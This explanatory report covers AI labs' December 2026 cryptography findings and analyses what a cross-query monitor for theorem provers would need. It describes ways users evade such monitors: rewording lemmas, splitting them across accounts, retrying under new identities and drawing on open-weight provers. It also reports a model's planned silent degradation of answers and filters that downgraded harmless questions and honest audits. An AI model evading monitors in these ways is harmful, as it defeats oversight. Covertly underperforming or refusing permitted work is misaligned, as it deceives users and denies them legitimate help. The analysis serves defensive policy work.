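In November 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to press accounts, the restricted areas were lattices, factoring, discrete logarithms and Boolean satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT. OpenAI also limited access to the results of its research on breaking encryption to staff who needed them for their work.

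These details all come from one report by The Information, a technology news site that had seen Chen's message. OpenAI has not confirmed it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the message to mid-November, about two weeks before the report appeared.

Other outlets differ on how much was restricted. Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken* reports that Chen asked researchers to stop using AI for mathematical and algorithmic problems, which would rule out a large part of the company's research. The Free Press Journal gives a narrower account, based on a clarification by Stephanie Palazzolo, the reporter who broke the story. It says that OpenAI was continuing its cryptography work, but that staff were not to put cryptography questions to the models or run their own open-ended research on the subject. This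 account is more credible because Palazzolo saw the message.

Chen compared the danger to PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the web. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on October 21, and some organisations took their sites offline as attacks increased. A weakness in the mathematics of a cipher could take much longer to fix, because every system that uses the cipher would have to switch to another. Banks, for example, would have to test the new cipher with payment processors.

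The restriction blocks nearly everyone, so OpenAI does not need to tell honest users from attackers. Its researchers presumably had honest reasons for their questions, but most of them lost access. The company decides who keeps access based on their job, without judging each lemma.

### What a list of topics would catch

A company that sells access to a prover could apply the same kind of rule to its customers. Once it bans questions about factoring, even a simple classifier can block most of them, and nobody has to work out what each lemma might help prove. Spreading the questions over several accounts wouldn't help an attacker, since the rule applies to everyone. But the rule stops an attack only if every completion set includes at least one lemma that the classifier recognises as part of a banned topic.

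The methods described earlier give a rough test of the four reported topics:

| Method | Steps a topic list would probably catch | Steps it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic sieve | The squares lemma, when worded as a statement about factors | Counting smooth numbers, linear algebra over two elements, Euclid's algorithm |
| Attack on SIDH | None | Kani's theorem, the formulas for genus-two curves |
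| Attack on HAWK | The search for short vectors in the new lattice | The lemma about 2 × 2 matrices |
| Attack on shortened AES | None, unless the user writes the cipher as a logical formula | The fingerprint that replaces 256 table lookups |

Adding "cryptography" to the list would catch the AES attack and any request that mentioned SIDH, but not Kani's theorem, which is about curves. Similarly, a ban on lattices wouldn't cover the polygon problem unless the company knew of Regev's proof connecting the two. Experts would therefore have to maintain a list of topics just as they would a watch-list of hazardous results, although the list of topics makes individual decisions easier.

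Topic bans hinder honest users more when the topics are broad. Students meet factoring in any number theory course, and lattices are useful in the study of crystals and in optimisation. Boolean satisfiability is broader still. Engineers check chip designs with programs that solve such problems, and Lean has a proof tool that relies on one. Because the problem is NP-complete, a user can translate any problem in NP into it, including the search for a proof of limited length. Banning every such translation would therefore rule out theorem proving itself. If the ban covered only the usual wording, it would mainly stop people who had no reason to disguise their questions.

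If 2% of a prover's million daily requests concerned the listed topics, a ban would block about 20,000 requests a day, even if only ten of them, or none, came from attackers. A ban is easier to accept inside a laboratory, where a research director can let a few people continue and knows who they are and what they are working on.

### Two weeks of outside review

Anthropic shared its lattice papers with several outside cryptographers on November 16, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and waited until November 30 to publish them. It also gave drafts to the US government. In its announcement, which the newsletter thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said it had tested whether the main method could be extended into a practical threat to widely deployed systems and found that it could not. It said it was releasing the most important papers and proofs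 in full so that others could test them, find their limits and use them to design stronger standards.

Rumours started before the two weeks were over. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly withholding "bombshells", and on November 26 *Nature* published an article about a rumoured break of internet encryption. According to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026), the cryptocurrency company Coinbase wrote in a blog post that the rumours centred on a fast method of factoring large numbers. Anthropic's papers contained no such method.

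On November 29 Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed and posted a hash of a paper's title. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to turn back into it. But someone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by computing its hash, and by 7:10 the next morning the title was public. The title named the problems and the algorithm's approximate speed. It revealed to specialists that a method existed and which lattices to study, though it was not enough to carry out an attack.

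The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members include Matthew Green and Ryan Williams, appeared the same weekend. It was set up to review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them (The Block, *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks*, 2026). Steve Weis of Anthropic posted a link to its website, and many people took this as a sign that the company was about to announce a break. Weis replied that the group was independent and he had not meant to hint at anything. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) notes the irony that a group created to give measured advice added to the speculation.

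The delay did give outsiders time to check the work. On the day Anthropic published, the group could already report that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. Without that assessment, the rumours might have lasted longer.

### The NSA's advisory and its reported request

On December 2 the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, operators should find out where they depend on older cryptography, require the new algorithms in purchases, plan to replace hardware that cannot be updated, and leave enough memory and processing power for future changes of algorithm.

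In a separate joint statement that day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. An American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the discovery as new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

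Replacing a vulnerable cryptographic scheme reduces the harm that a hazardous result can do, even if an attacker obtains the result by combining lemmas undetected. But replacement cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored in the hope of reading them later.

On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also tried to restrict the research itself. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to assign any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal notes that neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed the request.

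*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account three days later. Since the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the laboratories to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not determine whether all the laboratories complied.

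VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Holding back a model would be a much broader control than a filter, because it withholds every lemma the model could prove, including the harmless ones. Nobody has published the criteria or said whether any of these models were held back because of their skill in cryptanalysis.

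The reported request went further than the 1981 scheme. Inman's reviewers could have asked an author not to publish a discovery already made, while a pause in research can prevent the discovery, or at least leave it to someone else. The terms of the 1981 scheme were also public, so researchers could debate them and Davida could publish his dissent.

### The companies' case for delay

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that is in use. They said they had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

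They argued for looking for weaknesses because finding them early gives defenders time to act, and because people come to trust a cipher after it survives repeated attempts to break it. They also cited Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interpreted this passage as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running such tests.

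Goldwasser argues against stopping the research, but this does not settle whether to publish the results, because a company can look for weaknesses and keep its methods private while others replace the vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic chose this course and plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

The value of keeping a method secret depends on how soon someone else would find it. If adversaries are equally likely to make the discovery in any given week and would need a year on average, the chance that the secret lasts seven months, until about the end of June, is e^(−7/12), or 56%. If they would need only three months on average, the chance falls to about 10%. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that rediscovery may be quick, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

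A pause in research would protect the public if adversaries could steal the discovery from a laboratory but could not make it themselves. If they could make it themselves, a pause would mainly deprive defenders of a warning. The NSA's reported proposal of a small team, like OpenAI's need-to-know rule, is a compromise that lets some research continue while giving thieves fewer targets, but it also leaves fewer people to notice an error or think of a defence.

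### Objections to secrecy

The mathematician Elliot Glazer called Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers a failed attempt at "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning those affected before publishing a flaw. Glazer thought this result did not need such treatment, and blamed everyone who had kept the secret for weeks for causing unnecessary panic. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also criticised the communications on December 2, the day of the official warnings. People who maintain affected systems cannot tell what to replace first from a warning that names no algorithm.

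Thezvi replied that people always object to warnings until something goes badly wrong. Some critics had assumed that because the lattice result was harmless in the short term, the laboratories had nothing more serious, and the later announcement proved them wrong. Knodel also defended the delay and would have preferred everyone to wait for the disclosure instead of speculating.

Glazer's complaint is reasonable for an attack that nobody could run, though Anthropic needed some time for outsiders to confirm this. It applies much less to weaknesses in cryptography that people already use, because immediate publication would give attackers the method while most defenders were still planning replacements.

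Eurasia Review proposes that review groups issue short, dated updates that separate what is known from what must stay confidential and say what action, if any, people should take. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact in 2032 at 2.8% and, a week later, after more observations, at 0.001%. Cryptographers can explain such changes less freely, because details might help an attacker. Even the brief statement of December 5 revealed some information by ruling out NIST's post-quantum standards and any connection with the lattice papers.

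### The review group's recommendations

In its statement on the lattice papers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group urged AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they devoted to each. Chris Peikert, one of its members, had asked on November 20 for academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* adds that he also asked for enough computing time for proper tests. Peikert argued that uncertainty about what AI can break "does real damage" because it may lead people to abandon sound schemes.

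Failed attacks are easier to share than successful ones. Anthropic reported that it had found no improvement in non-quantum attacks on the mainstream lattice systems, and the group treated this as meaningful evidence for the security of the systems without structured lattices. Such a report can help an attacker avoid some dead ends, but it does not give them a working method. It is more informative if it states how much effort went into the attack, because a failure after an hour is weak evidence of a cipher's strength.

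The group also recommended that people who use cryptography continue the move to post-quantum standards, choose the highest security level each application can support and make schemes easy to replace. It encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even if some were less efficient. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both schemes. Someone collecting lemmas would therefore need a completion set that covers two attacks, and discovering one missing lemma would be less likely to cause an immediate disaster.

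The group's powers are unclear. According to Mediasat, the group did not explain on its website at launch how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Its members serve in a personal capacity. They can assess what a laboratory sends them, but no public information suggests that they can demand a result or inspect a model.

### What the companies have said about safeguards

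The joint statement has one sentence about safeguards on the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening these safeguards on both the models they sell and those they use internally, so that the models do not assist with "new attacks on widely used cryptography".

The companies' statement omits nearly everything that would determine whether the safeguards can stop aggregation. The companies have not said whether a screen checks each answer alone, a whole conversation or a longer record, or whether it blocks entire topics. They have published no figures for attacks caught or honest requests refused, and have not said how a cryptographer could get an exception. The statement does not mention theorem provers or formal proofs.

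Taken literally, the phrase "new attacks on widely used cryptography" would let the models explain published attacks to students and help reviewers test proposed schemes such as HAWK, which nobody relied on yet. But a proposal can later become a standard, as ML-KEM did in 2024, and by then a user may have collected lemmas about it for years. "Helping to develop" could also include proving an ordinary lemma that someone later uses in an attack. A filter could enforce a ban on finished attacks, but enforcing this wider reading would require information about what the user plans to combine.

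Safeguards on a company's own service also do not cover copies of a model that run elsewhere. The Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI has released models that people can run on their own computers. An attacker could ask one of these for any lemma that the monitored service refuses, provided the downloaded model can prove it.

The companies have the best chance of catching aggregation by their own staff, because they can require employees to use named accounts and record which project each query belongs to. Neither has said whether it keeps such records or how it would link requests from a customer with several accounts. VandeHei notes that the laboratories police themselves, so outsiders cannot readily check whether the safeguards work.

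## What monitoring a theorem prover across queries would require

A cross-query monitor for a theorem prover would need six parts. Nobody has published a complete one, but companies already run some of the parts for general-purpose models, and researchers have prototyped others.

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A record of requests, with links between accounts | In commercial use for general-purpose models |
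| A way to match differently worded statements | Research prototypes |
| A map of how the user's lemmas connect to known mathematics | Public research data, which nobody is known to have used for monitoring |
| A watch-list of hazardous results | Reported only as a list of topics for OpenAI's staff |
| A test of how close a user is to a watched result | A proposal without any published trial |
| A response to alarms | In commercial use for other subjects |

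### Keeping a record and linking accounts

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Automated systems examine the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

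Keeping queries for thirty days may be too short for mathematics. The theorem showing that one new symmetry would endanger HAWK was public for about a year before anyone found the symmetry. If a user's project lasts longer than thirty days, the company never holds all the lemmas at once. It could store a hash of each lemma to protect privacy, but two wordings of the same lemma would have unrelated hashes.

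Some business customers would not accept even 30 days of data retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible organisations may use its Fable models without storage until a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed this system with more than 100 customers and that it keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Alerts also go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system could help a bank catch a rogue employee, but it offers no protection if the customer itself is collecting lemmas.

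OpenAI is testing a similar system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). For a prover, a signal computed from only one customer's data could not show whether that customer's lemmas combine with another's to give a hazardous result.

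Companies can sometimes link accounts set up to look separate. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI laboratories that were using Claude's answers to train their own models. The evidence included IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

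These campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 per account. Someone collecting twenty lemmas would leave far fewer traces. The report also covers only campaigns that Anthropic found, so it does not show what share of linked accounts the company can detect.

### Recognising the same lemma in different words

A monitor must also recognise when two requests ask for the same mathematics. Having a prover check whether each statement implies the other does not work for statements that have proofs, because the prover can prove either one outright and ignore the other. This check would treat "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" as equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that stronger provers make the problem worse, since they can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent. Every lemma that a prover returns has a proof, so the check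 would match all of them with one another.

Li and colleagues instead accept a match only if a chain of simple steps leads from each statement to the other. They allow four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as swapping two assumptions
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, which could turn "7 divides n" into "n leaves remainder 0 on division by 7"
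- adding a variable or filling one in, which could turn a claim about every n into a claim about n = 10
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one half of an "and".

A monitor would need to look for a chain of simple steps in only one direction, from the user's lemma to a sensitive one. If such a chain exists, the user effectively has the sensitive lemma, even if no chain leads back.

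On 1,303 pairs of Lean statements, an automatic search for such chains found 65.6% of the true matches and accepted no false ones. In another test, a language model wrote the proofs and a program checked that they used only permitted steps. This method found 81% of 407 equivalent pairs and accepted none of 104 non-equivalent ones. The check was needed because, under two of the four prompts, the model had proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs.

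These pairs came from attempts to translate mathematics faithfully, but an attacker would choose wordings that are hard to match. Even if each rewording independently had only a 19% chance of escaping, at least one of three would escape about 47% of the time. Many of the pairs the automatic search missed required building a new object to use in the other statement. The committee version of the dependence lemma would probably need a similar step, because someone has to turn each committee into a vector.

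The search took a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. At that speed, comparing one lemma with all 283,067 theorems in Mathlib would take about six and a half days, so the monitor would need a faster way to select likely matches first.

A formal statement may also not mean what it seems to. Rute (2025), writing in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion among Lean users, lists several causes: a faulty definition in the AI's code or in Mathlib itself, a misleading display on screen, and code that changes the meaning of a symbol. Rute was concerned with whether large AI-written proofs are correct, but a user could also deliberately hide a lemma's subject behind new definitions. The monitor should therefore replace new terms with their definitions before comparing statements. Rute suggests tracing definitions back to widely used ones and proving small test theorems that determine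 exactly what each one means. SafeVerify, a program Rute recommends, checks that a proof has the same statement as a reference file, but the company would have no reference file for a new request.

Experts can disagree about what counts as the same statement. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) describes two versions of an exercise about a group with 1,365 elements. The second adds two assumptions about the group's size that already follow from that number. The dataset's original label for the pair was "inequivalent", but the paper's checking program certified the two versions as equivalent. Li and colleagues labeled 369 pairs in the same dataset as equivalent, compared with 471 under the original labels.

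### Connecting the lemmas to known mathematics

The monitor would next need to find what the user's lemmas could lead to. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dependency graph of 11.7 million theorem-like statements from mathematics papers and 388,105 definitions and theorems from 25 Lean projects. A company could add a user's lemmas to a private copy of the graph and look for watched results near them.

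For Lean projects, a program reads the dependencies from code that Lean has already checked. For ordinary papers, it has to infer many of them from cross-references and notation. Kurgan and colleagues had a language model check the dependencies that programs proposed for 500 papers. The model accepted 9,855, rejected 4,626 and found another 6,372 that the programs had missed. By this measure, nearly a third of the proposed dependencies were wrong, and the programs found only about 61% of the real ones.

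The two halves of the graph are also poorly connected. The judge confirmed 47,952 matches between a Lean statement and a statement in a paper, but the program found no candidate for 172,311 of the 385,657 Lean statements searched.

A short path in the graph does not necessarily mean that two theorems are mathematically close, since both may simply depend on the definition of a whole number. Li, Peng and colleagues found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) that the most central items in Mathlib reflect the machinery of the Lean language more than mathematical relevance. They also found that the library's logical structure often cuts across the categories people use to organise it, so a monitor could not safely ignore distant subjects.

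A more basic limitation is that the graph contains only connections someone has already made. It could show that a user was following a published route, such as the one to the quadratic sieve. But in early 2022 it would have had no connection between Kani's theorem and SIDH, because that connection was the new idea in the attack. The graph would therefore be more useful for choosing cases for a stronger test than for raising alarms directly.

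### Writing the watch-list

Each entry on the watch-list must describe a hazardous result precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which is difficult in cryptanalysis. "There is a method that factors every number" is easy to prove, because trial division is one. Adding a time limit does not fully solve the problem. For any particular RSA key, a very fast program that prints the factors exists, because the factors could be written into it, but nobody knows which program it is. Similarly, two files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding them may be impractical.

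An entry should therefore require an explicit method and a limit on the computation it needs at the key sizes people use. If the entry limited only how fast that computation grows as keys get larger, the lattice algorithm of November 2026 might satisfy it, even though nobody could run that algorithm against the real standards. Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that Lean proofs about attacks such as the one on AES depend heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. The people who write the watch-list would need the same expertise.

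A company's staff know its prover best but may not know every scheme in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has broader knowledge, but it has no public authority to tell a company what to monitor. A government agency might know of secret weaknesses, but one that breaks foreign codes could have reasons to leave some of them off the list.

Listing targets is safer than listing methods. An entry for "recover a SIKE key" would have covered the 2022 attack without mentioning Kani's theorem or genus-two curves. But the list can include only targets that the people writing it have thought of, and outside cryptography a hazardous theorem may not have such an obvious target. OpenAI's reported list of topics does not require exact statements, but it covers much more harmless mathematics.

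The list would also be valuable to an attacker, because its most urgent entries would concern weaknesses that someone has found but defenders have not yet fixed. For example, to stop users from rediscovering the unnamed weaknesses of December 2026, a monitor would need entries that identify the algorithms. Anyone who maintained the list could leak those entries, and users could infer them from the monitor's refusals. Decoy entries for sound schemes would make the list harder to interpret, but they would also make the monitor refuse some queries without protecting anyone.

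### Measuring the distance to a hazardous result

A company could use the prover itself to estimate how much a user's lemmas help. Let H be a watched result, K public knowledge and S the lemmas that the user has obtained. Let C(H | K) be the average cost of reaching H with a particular prover that starts from K, and let C(H | K, S) be the cost if it also starts with S. The distance test would compare the two:

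reduction in cost = C(H | K) / C(H | K, S).

If it would cost $100,000 for the prover to reach H from public knowledge but only $1,000 with the user's lemmas, the lemmas have made H 100 times cheaper. The company should also consider the remaining cost by itself, because a hundredfold reduction matters little if reaching H would still cost a billion dollars.

The reduction can be much larger than the cost of proving the lemmas. A prover that proved all of S for $50 could have done so on its own if it had known which lemmas to prove. Nearly all of the $99,000 saving therefore comes from the choice of lemmas, which reflects the user's plan. In principle, the test could detect this plan even if every lemma is ordinary.

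Before releasing a new lemma, the company would have to test it together with the whole record of earlier lemmas, since some lemmas help produce a hazardous result only in combination.

Nobody can measure how much computation a prover needs to reach a result that no prover has reached. A practical test would instead give the prover a fixed amount of computation, with and without the user's lemmas, and compare how often it succeeds. This comparison requires many runs. If the prover succeeded in one of twenty runs without the lemmas and four of twenty with them, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. Researchers could first try the test on known attacks, such as the one on HAWK, using a prover whose training data did not include them.

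The budget for each test must also match what an attacker could afford. A $10 test would probably miss a user who needed another $1,000 of computing and could pay for it. Yet even at $10 per test, checking a million accounts against 50 watched results would cost $500 million. Using the dependency graph to rule out 99.9% of these combinations first would cut the cost to $500,000, but it might also rule out the attack.

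A successful test would also produce the hazardous result, and thieves or staff could try to copy the cipher-breaking method from the company's computers. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses they announced in December while testing unreleased models. Distance tests would repeat such searches for many customers, sometimes using lemmas chosen by someone who already had a plan. They would also be hard to reconcile with the NSA's reported request to confine such research to small teams.

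One precaution would be to run the test on isolated computers that output only an estimate of how much computation an attack would need and delete everything else. Earlier writers on AI safety imagined a theorem-proving oracle with similarly limited output. Staff would still learn that an attack was within reach, which would help anyone trying to find it. Deleting the method would also make it harder to warn the people who rely on the cipher. Another option is to test for a bottleneck lemma instead of the finished attack, but this may offer little protection. In HAWK's case the bottleneck was a new symmetry, and most of the remaining steps were already public.

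The test measures what a set of lemmas makes possible, not what the user intends, so a researcher checking HAWK's security for NIST could have received the same score as an attacker.

### Responding to alarms

Suppose a prover has a million accounts, ten of which are hostile. A monitor that detects 90% of hostile accounts and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise nine genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million.

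Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic. The monitor for unlinked accounts that Brown and colleagues tested had a rate of about 1.5% when attacks were rare.

If an expert needed two hours to examine each alarm, all 1,009 would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Rute expects human review to become a bottleneck even for checking large AI-written proofs. Reviewing alarms would be harder, because the expert would have to recognise a possible attack and judge whether the user had an honest reason to want the lemmas.

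A second automatic check could reduce this work. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about eight true alarms and ten false ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors. If the first check mainly flagged cryptographers, the distance test might well flag the same people again, because their lemmas would bring them closer to an attack.

With so many false alarms, the first response should do little harm to an honest user. The company could hold back a proof for a day while it ran further checks. That would be a nuisance, but closing accounts could end many research projects. A prover is better suited to delay than a chatbot. Sun and colleagues note that chatbot services try to start their answers quickly and cannot take back text they have shown, whereas mathematicians may already wait hours for a proof. If the alarm still looked serious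 after the checks, the company could ask what the project was for or check the user's identity, and refuse the lemma only if the answers were unsatisfactory.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that after strong criticism from users, the company switched within days to a visible downgrade to a weaker model. The safety filters still caught harmless requests. The question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade one day, but not when the writer tried it again later.

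Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that Fable 5 also sent honest developers to the weaker model when they wanted to check cryptocurrency programs for the same flaws a thief would look for.

A prover could also fall back to a weaker system. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the weaker system could not return a subtly wrong one, but it would fail more often. A mathematician who didn't know about the downgrade might spend weeks looking for another approach to a lemma that the stronger prover could have proved.

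### The cost to honest mathematicians

The record would contain unpublished research. A list of requested lemmas can show what theorem a mathematician hopes to prove and how, and mathematicians get much of their credit for being first. A distance test could lead the company's prover to complete a customer's theorem before the customer did. The company would need rules on who could see such a proof and whether the proof could be used to train later models.

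CX Today advises business customers to ask whether a promise of "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and who controls the encryption keys. These questions matter for mathematicians too, because an alert that only names a watched result reveals a good deal about the user's work, even if the lemmas stay private.

The false alarms would fall unevenly across users. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to cryptographers and number theorists and received all 1,000 false alarms, the average rate would still be 0.1%, but each of these specialists would have a 10% chance of receiving one. They are also among the people most likely to notice a weakness and report it.

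### Lemmas that the company never receives

A user can prove some lemmas by hand, find others in the literature and get the rest from another provider or from an open-weight prover, which anyone can download and run. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists two open-weight provers from 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April) and Goedel-Prover-V2 (August). Both solved about 88% of miniF2F, a set of olympiad and school problems. On the much harder PutnamBench, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. Aleph-Prover solved 668 of 672 in January 2026, but open-weight models have had time to improve since then.

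Suppose a user needs twenty lemmas and can prove fifteen of them with an open-weight model. The company would receive only the other five, so its record would look much less like an attack. The distance test would also underestimate the user's progress. The company could easily prove the missing fifteen with its own prover, but it would not know which lemmas the user had chosen.

The five remaining lemmas would be the difficult ones, however, and fewer honest users might want them. Companies might therefore do best to focus their monitoring on lemmas that only the strongest provers can prove.

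Providers could also share information. Anthropic says it already gives other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities technical indicators about the accounts behind distillation campaigns. An indicator might be an internet address or a pattern of account activity. To detect aggregation across several provers, companies might also have to share the lemmas themselves, which would give a customer's unpublished mathematics to competitors.

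### Measures that do not depend on detection

Some measures reduce the danger even if nobody can tell which users are hostile.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Does it still help if the attacker gets some lemmas elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified access | People who cannot prove who they are or show a professional need | Yes, if the remaining lemmas need the restricted prover |
| Limits on accounts and retries | Users who share accounts or often try again | Partly, though the attacker needs fewer requests |
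| Withholding the strongest prover | Everyone who would use it | Yes, until another prover can supply the missing lemmas |
| Replacing vulnerable cryptography | Organisations that have to change their systems | Yes |

Companies already restrict some models to users they have vetted. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A vetted user could still misuse a prover or lose control of an account, but vetting makes monitoring more practical. If one of 2,000 vetted accounts were hostile, the monitor described above would raise about two false alarms, and roughly one alarm in three would be genuine. Restricting a prover to vetted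 users would exclude many amateurs and students, although they could still use a weaker prover for ordinary lemmas.

Limits on new accounts and retries make it harder for an attacker to keep trying until a request gets through. Even a monitor that recognises honest users' groups well enough to stop every single-attempt attack becomes much less effective when people can retry. Sun and colleagues calculated that if such a monitor could deny at most 1% of matched benign requests, 37% of attacks would succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. In simulations, attackers who learned from refusals did best when they used a new identity for every request.

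A limit on the total number of requests would do much less, since an honest mathematician could easily need twenty lemmas. A fee for each account might not help much either, because twenty accounts at $100 each would cost $2,000, compared with about $100,000 for the computing behind the HAWK attack. Identities have to be hard to obtain as well as expensive. Retry limits would also inconvenience honest users, because provers often fail on the first attempt.

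If a company withholds its strongest prover, nobody outside the company can use it to obtain lemmas, so the company doesn't need to distinguish attackers from honest users or know the hazardous result in advance. This protection lasts only until another developer offers a prover of similar strength, and it doesn't prevent misuse by the company's own staff.

Of these measures, only replacing vulnerable cryptography also works against someone who proves every lemma at home. The transition is well under way. The network company Cloudflare reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already used post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for US federal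 agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027.

Hardware will take longest to replace. Many devices use digital signatures to check that their built-in software is genuine, and some cannot change the signature scheme after they leave the factory. MeriTalk reports that the NSA wants operators to prioritise these components. Withholding a prover for a few months could give organisations time to update websites and servers, but equipment with a fixed signature scheme could remain vulnerable as long as it is in use.

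The new schemes could also have weaknesses, which is a reason to use hybrids. But the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio warns against pausing the transition over the November lattice results, since organisations would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.
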